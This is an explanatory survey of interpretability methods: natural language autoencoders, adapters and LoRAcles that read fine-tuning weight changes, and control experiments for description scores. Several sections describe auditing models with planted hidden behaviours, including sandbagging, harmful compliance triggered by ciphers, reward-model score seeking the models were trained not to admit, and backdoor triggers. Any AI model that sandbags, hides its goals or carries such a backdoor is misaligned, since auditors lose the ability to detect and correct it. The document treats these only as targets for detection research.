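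The summaries are educated guesses by a model that was given the passage but not the activation. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions deliberately encourage a certain kind of answer and introduce unknown biases. The style of the summaries, short paragraphs with topic headings, lasts through the rest of training. Some patterns in their content may last too, because later training removes a pattern only if doing so improves the reconstruction or another part of the reward.

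### Learning from the round trip

After the warm start, training no longer requires the summaries. At each step, the verbalizer describes a batch of activations, the reconstructor predicts the activations from the descriptions, and both models learn from the errors.

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. Its guess is a list of numbers, so training can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjust the weights accordingly. This calculation can't be applied directly to the verbalizer, because its effect on the error depends on which words it chooses, and a word like "river" can't be changed slightly the way 0.5 can be changed to 0.51.

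The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning instead. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and a description gets a higher reward if it leads to a smaller error. Suppose four descriptions lead to errors of 0.20, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.08. The average error is 0.14, so training makes the verbalizer more likely to write text like the fourth description and less likely to write text like the first. A penalty also limits how far its writing style drifts.

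The researchers take the logarithm of the error before using it as a reward. When they informally tried training without the logarithm, training was slower, but the writing was substantially better and more coherent at the same FVE. Two verbalizers can therefore be equally useful for reconstruction but produce descriptions that differ a lot in readability.

Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the FVE by about the same amount. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Going from 0.35 to 0.7 reduces the squared error from 65% to 30% of the error from always predicting the average activation, which is a large improvement for a text of a few hundred words. But 30% is still a lot to leave out, and the FVE doesn't show whether the missing part matters for the model's behaviour.

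Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, called Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles. It also pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor, and its training has a supervised warm start followed by reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting. The name refers to the round trip from activation to description and back, which is like checking a translation by translating it back. Roger and Greenblatt proposed a similar design, called Consistency Lens, in 2023.

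### Five tests of the information in a description

A higher FVE means that a description helps the reconstructor more, but not necessarily that it helps a person. The researchers therefore chose five situations in which they could predict something the activations should contain, and tested whether it could be recovered from the descriptions. They trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, using activations from two-thirds of the way through each model. Test scores improved as the FVE rose.

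Some gains were small. On the classification test, the compute-intensive second stage raised the score of the NLA for Opus 4.6 from 83% after the warm start to 86%, removing only about a sixth of the remaining mistakes. The researchers suggest that the activation may not contain the missing information, the test may be noisy, or the information may be hard to put into words. Whatever the reason, a large rise in FVE doesn't imply a similar rise in what a reader can learn.

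The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout but the best results on four of the five tests. Differences between the target models may account for this, so FVE is more useful for following one NLA through its training than for ranking different NLAs. The tests show that descriptions became more informative during training, but not that an NLA reveals anything the text doesn't, because a language model that had read only the original text would probably also do well on all five. The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text, at a rate that stays roughly flat during training.

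Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an NLA's verbalizer is a good starting point for an activation oracle. They took verbalizers for Opus 4.6 from several stages of training and trained them to answer questions with Pan and colleagues' data. All of them did better than an oracle that started from plain Opus 4.6, but more reinforcement learning did not reliably help, and the verbalizer with only the warm start was sometimes the best. Pretraining an oracle to reproduce the text before an activation often worked just as well and took less compute. After two or three million such examples, though, the oracles' output on one test was an attempted reconstruction of the preceding text instead of an answer to the question.

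### Editing a description to change the model

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, a researcher can edit a description and see what the edit does to the target model. The reconstructor processes both the original and the edited description, and subtracting the first result from the second gives a vector Δ for the edit. The researcher then adds this vector to the target model's real activation:

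h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. Using the difference means that whatever the reconstructor gets wrong in the same way both times cancels out.

In the first experiment, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model normally completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then added the resulting vector at that one token. When the vector was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and the most common endings were "mouse" (in one case, "a ferocious mouse") and "house".

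The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited description did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning, so the choice of layer may partly explain the failure in Opus 4.6. The successes are also somewhat ambiguous, because a vector made by inserting the word "mouse" might just make the model more likely to write "mouse".

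The second experiment avoids this ambiguity. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number, though it always gave an odd one without the formula. The descriptions mentioned that even numbers were rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula, averaged the resulting vectors, and added the average at that token. This made odd answers much more likely, and it worked better than adding a random vector. Every answer was still a number, so the added vector had not simply disrupted the model's output.

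Since the edit doesn't tell the model to choose an odd number, it seems to have changed something the model uses to choose. That is good evidence that this part of the description matches the model's computation, though it doesn't support the description's other claims. However, changing the size of the reward could greatly change how often the model gave even answers, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface. They also ran both experiments on examples where they already had a good idea what the activation contained, so success rates may be lower for descriptions that surprise them.

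### Cost and expressiveness compared with sparse autoencoders

NLAs take much more compute than SAEs. On Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took about 576 chip-hours (a day and a half on 16 H100 chips) and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Karvonen and colleagues trained an activation oracle for a 70-billion-parameter model in 90 chip-hours, on somewhat newer chips.

Using an NLA also takes a lot of computation. An SAE can find the features in an activation with a single small calculation, and their labels can be reused. An NLA has to write about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation means writing about five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything longer impractical, which rules out describing everything a model does during its training. Researchers therefore have to pick which tokens to examine, and they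 may miss important ones.

An NLA can express how concepts are related. An SAE might report that features for "French", "user" and "doubt" are active, while an NLA's sentence can specify whether the model doubts that the user speaks French or the user doubts something written in French. An SAE is also limited to the concepts in its dictionary, which may leave out rare ones, while a verbalizer can use any words. In an experiment with a deliberately misaligned model, the NLA described a hidden motive that the SAE had no clear feature for. An NLA also doesn't need a question, so it can suggest explanations that a researcher would not have thought to ask an oracle about.

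The SAE's simplicity makes its results easier to check, because a researcher can see exactly which direction in the activation produced each feature's strength. With an NLA, a researcher can't tell which part of the activation led to a particular sentence, and the verbalizer may have inferred part of its answer by itself. The NLA's creators therefore use it mainly to suggest explanations, which they then test with other methods, including SAE features.

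The two methods can also be combined. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) describe a public website with NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. A verbalizer sometimes produced a reasonable label when they gave it the direction of an SAE feature instead of an activation, although it was not designed for this. Labeling features this way is cheaper than having a leading commercial model analyze examples that activate them.

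Lin and Chanin also tried the reverse, giving an existing feature label to the reconstructor and comparing the result with the feature's direction, but the match was almost always very poor. They suspect the comparison is flawed, because a single feature's direction is quite different from the full activations that the reconstructor learned to produce. Comparing the label with the verbalizer's text gave more sensible scores, but both texts could share the same mistake. They call these trials "super unscientific" and have asked other researchers to test the idea properly.

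## Models trained to describe what fine-tuning changed

A natural language autoencoder describes one activation at a time, so a researcher looking for a hidden behaviour generally has to find an input that triggers it first. If the behaviour came from fine-tuning, the researcher may be able to find it by examining how the model's weights changed instead. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. It can plant a backdoor or have unintended effects. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) mentions models that became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and others that began to behave as if it were the 19th century after training on outdated bird names. Subtracting the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's gives the weight difference, which contains everything that fine-tuning changed.

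A small example shows why this could help with rare behaviours. Suppose fine-tuning adds a rank-one difference to a weight matrix, with read direction (0, 1) and write direction (2, 0). For the input (3, 0), the dot product with the read direction is 0, so the output stays the same. For the input (3, 1), the dot product is 1, so the output changes by (2, 0). Someone who tests only inputs like (3, 0) will not notice the change, even though both directions are in the weights.

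A LoRA adapter of rank r adds r rank-one matrices to a weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-one adapter has 8,192 numbers, while a full weight difference has about 16.8 million. Their small size makes adapters convenient inputs for other models. *Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman and Lim, 2024) proposed using adapters to predict how well a fine-tuned model would perform or whether it was harmful. More recent methods produce descriptions in words.

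### Diff Interpretation Tuning

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) started by making fine-tuned models with known changes. For each of 4,760 topics, such as the NBA, a language model wrote answers in the style of a fan. The researchers then trained a rank-one adapter to give such answers when the prompt began with a particular three-digit code, and ordinary answers otherwise.

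Next, they trained a single further adapter on 4,660 of these models. At each step, they added both adapters to the original model, asked "What topic have you been trained on?", and adjusted only the second adapter. If Δᵢ is the change in model i, A is the second adapter, q is the question and yᵢ is the correct answer, training minimises the average of

−log p(yᵢ | q, original weights + Δᵢ + A).

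The second adapter changes how the altered model responds to the question, so that the response describes the model itself. The adapter never receives Δᵢ as an input.

A judge model scored the reports on the 100 remaining models from 1 to 5, and those for Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76. Guesses based on the altered model's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored only 1.38, because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Asking the 20 questions with the trigger in front worked about as well as the adapter, but the adapter doesn't require the researcher to know the trigger. The adapter also scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character, which had never appeared in its training.

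The method could not find the triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the code instead of the topic, it got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. They suggest that reporting a behaviour only requires bringing it out, while reporting a trigger requires working backwards from a detector to the input it detects. The type of trigger also seems to matter. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) took the read directions of rank-one adapters and had a model write texts to match them. When the trigger was a theme, 69% of the texts named one of the themes, but when it was a three-digit number, none named a number.

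Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the headline behind a set of news stories, and it scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B. The headline adapter scored only 1.22 on models with hidden topics, and the topic adapter scored only 1.25 on the news models. Both scores are barely better than those from asking the altered models directly. The topic adapter did transfer to full fine-tunes, in which training can change every weight, doing well on those of Gemma3-4B and less well on those of Qwen3-4B.

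### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues tried to overcome the weak transfer with larger models and more varied training. They made 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories, mostly from Llama 3.3 70B. One model introduced errors only when asked to fix spelling, another played down fire risks, and others deliberately did badly on certain questions (sandbagging).

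The first stage of training works like Diff Interpretation Tuning. For the second stage, the researchers hold back a tenth of the models and have the adapter write reports on them. A judge model scores each report from 1 to 10. The researchers then train the adapter on pairs of reports, making the better report more likely than the worse one. The better report must score at least 7 and lead by at least 2 points. For a model that sandbags on number theory, "I sandbag on math problems" scores 7, so it could be paired with a vague claim about being helpful that scores 3. Some pairs set the true description against descriptions of unrelated behaviours.

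AuditBench is a set of 56 models with planted behaviours that they were also trained not to admit. Shenoy and colleagues gave an investigating agent the adapter and let it make ten guesses about each model. One of the guesses was correct in 59% of runs, compared with 53% with the next best tool and 44% with activation oracles. The adapter produced at least one correct report for 50 of the 56 models, or 89%. The agent's lower success rate suggests that correct reports are hard to tell from false ones.

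The adapters tended to report what a model does without identifying the trigger or the reason. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. Five guesses drawn from the adapter's reports included this compliance 57.8% of the time, but the reports never mentioned the cipher. Another model had 52 behaviours that all served the goal of getting high scores from a reward model, which grades answers during training. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never reported the goal.

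Very small adapters also work to some extent. On Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports, so the model already seems to have access to much of the information. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason, finding that LoRA fine-tuning often acts like adding the same vector to the activations for every input. Such a vector would still be present when someone asks the model about itself. This explanation works less well for behaviours that depend on a trigger.

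### False reports and memorised models

An introspection adapter's reports depend on the models it was trained on as well as the model it describes. When Shenoy and colleagues applied adapters to models without a planted behaviour, the adapters tended to report behaviours from their own training set. Including harmless roleplay models in the training set reduced the rate of correct reports on some of the harmful AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because it made the adapter more likely to report harmless behaviour.

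Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested a released introspection adapter on seven Qwen3-14B models with hidden behaviours and one without. They asked 100 questions five times each and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers was correct. The adapter succeeded on every question for a model that inserts French phrases into English replies, but on none for a model that switches to French entirely, where at least 99% of its answers named a wrong behaviour. The model that inserts French phrases may have been in the adapter's training set.

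Across all eight models, 59% of the introspection adapter's answers described hallucinated behaviours. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method, SAR, reduced this to 29%. SAR trains a new adapter for each model and needs that model's fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. Its reports do not seem to come from the data alone, because they were rarely correct until the model had acquired the behaviour.

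Part of the problem may be that a few hundred training models are easy to memorise. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, trained an adapter on 520 fine-tuned models and found that it had nearly memorised their descriptions within 300 steps. Its AuditBench results then stopped improving. Their remedy is to create extra training models by averaging the weights of two existing ones,

λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂,

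where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The correct answer for the new model is a description that combines both behaviours. With these averages as three-quarters of the training examples, the share of correct reports on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points, from about 15% to 20%. The gain was negligible for the hardest group of AuditBench models, and averaging can't supply kinds of behaviour that are missing from the original set.

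### LoRAcles

In *LoRAcles* (Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), researchers train LoRA adapters on small sets of ordinary documents, then train a language model, the LoRAcle, to answer questions about the documents from the adapters' weights. Each adapter in the published dataset was trained on between 1 and 22 web documents. The questions range from "Briefly, what's the topic of this training?" to requests for every fact and the tone. Because the documents supply the answers, the researchers don't need to plant behaviours and can use far more adapters, which avoids the shortage of training models. Results improved steadily up to 100,000 adapters.

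*LoRAcle*, the documentation for a version that reads changes to Qwen3-Coder-30B, describes how to turn weight changes into an input without running the fine-tuned model. Singular value decomposition splits each weight difference into rank-one parts, ordered by strength. For seven kinds of matrix in each of 48 layers, the method selects the 16 strongest parts and keeps either the read direction or the write direction of each, whichever lies in the space of the residual stream. This gives 7 × 48 × 16 = 5,376 vectors. The LoRAcle receives each vector at its own placeholder in the prompt, through the same scaling formula that activation oracles use.

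On 181 adapters kept out of training, the LoRAcle's loss was 1.80 with the right weights, 2.49 with random vectors and 2.68 with another adapter's weights. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 17%, 8% and 7% for each token of the correct answer. The LoRAcle's answers therefore depend on the weights, and another adapter's weights make its predictions worse than random vectors do. It is reliable about topics but sometimes attaches a fact to the wrong name, perhaps partly because the input contains only one side of each matrix and doesn't specify which read direction belongs with which write direction.

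Schamphelaere and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on AuditBench. They describe LoRAcles as the first tools with any real success at naming semantic triggers, which depend on a prompt's meaning rather than an exact code. But LoRAcles hallucinate, and they currently recover only the most noticeable changes, which limits their use on models whose fine-tuning changed many things at once.

### Comparing the AuditBench scores

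The published scores measure different things. *LoRAcle KL-distill N=11k* reports results for a LoRAcle also trained on 11,000 adapters with planted personas. The paper counts a model as a success if any of the LoRAcle's answers matches the planted behaviour. Goel and colleagues' Diff Interpretation Tuning predates AuditBench, so it has no AuditBench score of its own, although Boëlle and colleagues started from much the same method.

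| Method | Model | What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection adapter with an agent | Llama 3.3 70B | One of ten guesses is correct | 59% |
| Introspection adapter alone | Llama 3.3 70B | At least one report is correct | 89% |
| Adapter with averaged models | Qwen3-14B | Share of all reports that are correct | about 20% |
| LoRAcle, documents only | Qwen3-14B | Any answer is correct | 51.8% |
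| LoRAcle, documents and personas | Qwen3-14B | Any answer is correct | 72.8% |

The 72.8% is not evidence that LoRAcles are better than introspection adapters, because the two were tested on different models and scored differently. The same LoRAcle succeeded on only 33.3% of a separate set of unfamiliar models. A score that counts any correct answer as a success also does not reflect how many wrong answers were given with it.

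AuditBench doesn't test how well these methods handle full fine-tunes, because all 56 of its models are LoRA fine-tunes, as *svd on weight differences for model auditing* points out. LoRAcles can describe some behaviours learned in a full fine-tune. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of a weight change. In full fine-tunes of a small model, the language model found the type of backdoor the method was designed to detect, but it found none in a LoRA adapter.

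Self-reports and weight readers are also likely to miss different things. A self-report comes from the altered model, so training that model not to disclose its changes can interfere with the report, and a behaviour that appears only after a trigger may have little effect on the answer. A LoRAcle avoids both problems because it never runs the altered model. However, it has to infer the whole network's behaviour from a compressed list of directions, and it can't detect a change that the compression leaves out. Both kinds of method work only for fine-tunes of the base model they were trained for.

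### Side effects that nobody planted

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adapters can report unintended changes. The researchers downloaded 213 adapters that others had published for Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B. For each one, they compared the original and fine-tuned models' answers to 1,523 prompts in 13 safety categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud. A judge model scored how far each answer complied with a harmful request, and the change in the average score showed whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither.

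The researchers trained an ordinary introspection adapter to report these changes, along with a new design called DAIA. In each layer, DAIA receives the output of the original weights and the output that fine-tuning adds as two separate inputs. The hardest test used fine-tuned models and safety categories that were both absent from training:

| Method | Correct direction, Qwen3-14B | Correct direction, Gemma3-12B |
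|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common training answer | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| DAIA | 56.3% | 51.9% |

The ordinary adapter did worse than always giving the same answer, and DAIA was clearly better only on Qwen3-14B. Results were better for new models in familiar categories. DAIA reached 72.6% there on Qwen3-14B, but always giving the most common answer would have been right 64.6% of the time.

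The fine-tuned models also wrote much better free-form reports with either adapter than without one. A judge model graded the reports against references that a language model wrote by comparing the original and fine-tuned models' answers to the safety prompts. An auditor who can run those prompts could get such a comparison directly, so the adapters are mainly useful as a first check that takes less work.

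## Control experiments on description scores

On Yoshida and colleagues' hardest test, the ordinary introspection adapter did worse than always giving the most common answer, which its score alone would not have shown. Every description score needs a comparison like this, because a description can score well for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. A control experiment removes what the score should depend on and checks whether the score falls.

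### Networks that have learned nothing

A method for finding what a network has learned should find less in a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of these models. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest. They also made a version that they expected to fail, in which a token got a new random vector each time it occurred.

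A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions with a fuzzing test. This is like the detection test, but some tokens in the passages are marked, and the judge model decides whether those tokens fit the description. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with inconsistent token vectors scored close to chance. Random versions of the smallest models did relatively worse.

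Random networks can score well because random weights don't destroy the structure of the text. If an activation is the sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives the sum of the same number of new directions, which an SAE can look for. A feature in a random network can therefore respond reliably to "river", and a description of it as a "river" feature would deserve its high score. That score is not evidence that training added anything.

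Commenters in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion, replied that the scoring is at fault, because features that respond to a single token are the easiest to label and random networks have many of them. One commenter noted that all three random-network examples in the paper's appendix were single-token features. The discussion also quotes a 2023 check by Anthropic on a one-layer model with random weights, in which the researchers found many single-token features but no sensible interpretation for the others.

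Heap and colleagues' measurements support this reply. They calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, as an entropy. A feature that responds only to "river" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four tokens has 2 bits. The entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay lower in the random ones. So SAEs seem to find more abstract features in trained networks. Heap and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that the average description score doesn't reflect the difference.

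Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. They froze the encoder's directions at their random starting values in one version and the decoder's in another. In a third, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on descriptions and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal SAEs.

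The third version matched the normal description scores, but its limit still lets an SAE learn quite a lot. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the main model in these tests, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions are therefore the better controls.

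### Descriptions as estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 10,000 places has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false signal, the analysis will find about ten false signals.

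*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem and needs a similar remedy. It proposes treating any explanation of a network as a statistical estimate that should have a margin of error and beat a stated alternative. The alternative might be the same network with all its weights randomised, with only one block randomised, or at an early stage of training. Each alternative tests something different. For example, randomising everything except the token vectors shows how much of a result they can produce without any trained layers.

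The researcher runs the entire method on B versions of the alternative and calculates

p = (1 + number of versions that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1).

If the real network scores higher than all 20 random ones, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one of the 20 scores at least as high as the real network, p is 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is not significant.

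The paper tries this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions. The other layers may still contain the information, since a token's own vector is often enough to tell whether it is a noun, and random layers preserve this. In a third test, probes predicted the map coordinates of places from Pythia-160m's activations. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variance. This fell to about 38% with random layers, and the last trained layers did clearly better than the random ones.

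An explanation that beats a random-network control may not be the only one that fits. Suppose a network's input is 0 or 1, units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. "The output comes from A" passes an ablation test because the output stays correct when B is removed. "The output comes from B" also passes, because the output stays correct when A is removed. The two explanations are equally simple, and ordinary inputs can't distinguish them. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out "the output comes from B". Setting B to 1 instead rules out "the output comes from A".

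*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers this the deeper problem and recommends reporting all the explanations the evidence can't distinguish. For neuron labels, that would mean publishing every label that fits about equally well, instead of the single label most pipelines produce. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

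A control can also change the description and leave the network unchanged. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that the evaluations in 19 studies, though they look very different, nearly all compare a list of the unit's activations on each input with a list of whether each input fits the description. The studies differ mainly in how they compute a score from the two lists.

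To see why the choice matters, take 10,000 passages, of which 100 mention rivers and another 100 mention lakes. A neuron is active on exactly the 100 river passages, half of which are about European rivers. Three labels then get these scores:

| Score | "rivers" | "rivers and lakes" | "European rivers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of activating passages that fit the label | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Precision: share of passages fitting the label that activate the neuron | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
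| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| Intersection over union | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The label "rivers and lakes" is wrong about half of the passages it covers, but its recall is perfect. Researchers measure recall when they show people only the most activating examples and ask whether the label fits. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on activating passages and the accuracy on all others, barely falls because the 100 lake passages are a small part of the 9,900 on which the neuron is inactive.

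Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for metrics that score descriptions. Both start with the correct label for a unit. One removes the label from a random half of the inputs that fit it, and the other adds it to random other inputs until twice as many have it. A usable metric should give a lower score after either change. To pass, the score had to drop by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units, which is a lenient standard. Of 18 metrics, only correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve clearly passed. The tests don't cover descriptions of a unit's effects on the output.

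Correlation passed only when the inputs were a fair sample. Bills and colleagues calculated it on a mixture of top-activating and random passages. With a mixture like this, adding false labels lowered the score for only 60% of units. In the river example, if a test set has 25 river passages and 25 random ones, there is a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) that none of the random ones mentions a lake. "Rivers and lakes" would then get exactly the same score as "rivers".

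Scores based on generated inputs have the opposite bias and can miss that a description is too narrow, which is a concern for systems like SIEVE and LINE. Pictures generated from "European rivers" would all activate the river neuron, but the test would not show that other rivers activate it too.

Random additions and removals are artificial, but real broader categories gave almost the same results. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons with known functions. Correlation did best, scoring 0.88 out of 1, but it scored only 0.66 on the mixture of top and random inputs.

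### Scoring without reading the description

Even with a good metric, the test items may give away the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for simple rules that score well on public test sets without using the description or the text.

The clearest case was the fuzzing data on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts descriptions of model features. In a passage that activates the feature, Neuronpedia's software marks the tokens whose activation is at least 0.3 times the highest in the passage. In passages that don't activate the feature, it marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. For example, if the activations in "The Danube flooded Vienna" are 0, 8, 2 and 2, three tokens are active but only "Danube" reaches the threshold of 2.4. If all the activating passages were like this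 one, each would have one mark and every other passage would have three.

Someone could then answer every question by counting marks. Chen tried this on 500 features of GPT-2 small, where activating passages had 1.9 marks on average and the others had 3.6. Answering "no" whenever a passage had the fixed number of marks gave a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the descriptions. Chen had to reconstruct the marks because the site doesn't store them, and using this rule requires knowing the fixed number. A rule that doesn't use that number still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

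Other test sets contain different clues to the answers. In most of Neuronpedia's short passages, the strongest activation falls on the ninth of 17 tokens. In OpenAI's data, the strongly activating passages come first in the file. Predicting high activation throughout the first five passages gave an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's token-by-token predictions from the descriptions. GPT-4 did not know the order of the file, so it could not have used this rule, but the result shows how high the correlation can be when a predictor recognises the right passages without identifying the right tokens in them.

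The data can contain a shortcut that the judge models don't use. When Chen marked the other passages in the same pattern as the activating ones, the counting rule did no better than chance, but the score of one judge, Llama 3.1 70B, changed by only 0.001. Another judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an activating passage whose middle token was unmarked, so it may have relied partly on position. Chen also found no clear evidence that the shortcuts change which features rank highest. The scores may therefore still be useful for comparing descriptions, but a score of 0.84 alone is not evidence that a description is good.

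Chen proposes a standard that would provide such evidence. The judge should score higher with the real description than any rule that ignores descriptions, and its score should drop to that rule's level or below when it gets another feature's description. On newly cut passages without the position shortcut, a commercial model's predictions had an average correlation with the true activations of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. For an open model with 8 billion parameters, the averages were 0.194 and 0.019. So models use the descriptions, though these correlations are much lower than the accuracies on the site might lead readers to expect.

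### What the describing model already knew

Any model that describes activations, including an activation oracle, may be recovering the input text or drawing on its own general knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested Patchscopes and a verbalizer trained on Pan and colleagues' LatentQA data for both possibilities. The paper defines privileged information as what a researcher can learn from the activations but not from the input text or from questioning the target model.

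The first experiment used a benchmark from earlier papers, with questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a control, an ordinary copy of the model received the text and the question, without any activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the control and the LatentQA verbalizer both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, the control scored higher than both methods. The verbalizers may do more than recover the text, but this benchmark can't be used to show that they do.

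Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had an ordinary model answer from the reconstruction. The ordinary model got 82% of the currencies right, compared with 79% for the verbalizer, and 76% of the sports, compared with 84% for the verbalizer. The activations therefore contain enough of the text to account for most of the verbalizer's success.

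To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned the target model on biographies of invented people. In the first version, each person's details fitted the background that the name suggested. In the second, the researchers shuffled the details among the people, and in the third, they made up both the names and the answers. These were the accuracies for country of origin:

| What the target model learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA verbalizer |
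|---|---|---|---|
| Details that fit the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled details | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Made-up names and details | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 3% score casts doubt on whether the 72% score shows success. With the shuffled biographies, the verbalizer's answers matched the original, unshuffled details more often than they matched what the target model had learned. The verbalizer seems to have recognised the name and guessed. With made-up details, where guessing doesn't help, both methods scored zero on all six attributes tested, although the target model had learned the facts.

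A score of zero could also mean that the activations given to the verbalizer didn't contain the facts, since a model might retrieve someone's favourite food only when asked about it. But Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles later had some success on a similar test, so it seems that better training can recover at least some of this information.

The reverse experiment avoids this difficulty. Li and colleagues taught the made-up facts to the verbalizer and gave it activations from a target model that had never seen them. A faithful verbalizer should fail, but the LatentQA one gave the "right" favourite food 45% of the time and the right country 12%. With at most ten possible answers to each question, luck could explain the 12%, but the 45% is hard to explain unless the verbalizer was reporting its own knowledge. The same could happen with an NLA, and a good reconstruction score would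 not rule it out.

### Controls for a new method

The controls a new method needs depend on what its descriptions claim. For labels of neurons or features, a reasonable minimum would be these four:

- Repeat the whole procedure on random versions of the network, including training a new SAE if the method uses one. If the trained network doesn't score higher, the score is not evidence of anything learned.
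- Give each unit another unit's label. The score should fall to the level of the best rule that ignores labels.
- Make correct labels broader and narrower, and check that both changes lower the score on inputs sampled in their natural proportions.
- Score the labels again on new text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) does this for descriptions of single weights, and scores fell more in ordinary models than in models trained to have few nonzero weights. Without the second score, the ordinary models would have looked more interpretable than they were.

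A control experiment must use the same labelling and scoring settings for the trained network and the random one. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices in the labelling and scoring procedure affect scores more than the design of the sparse autoencoder does, so a trained network's score from one paper can't be fairly compared with a random network's score from another.

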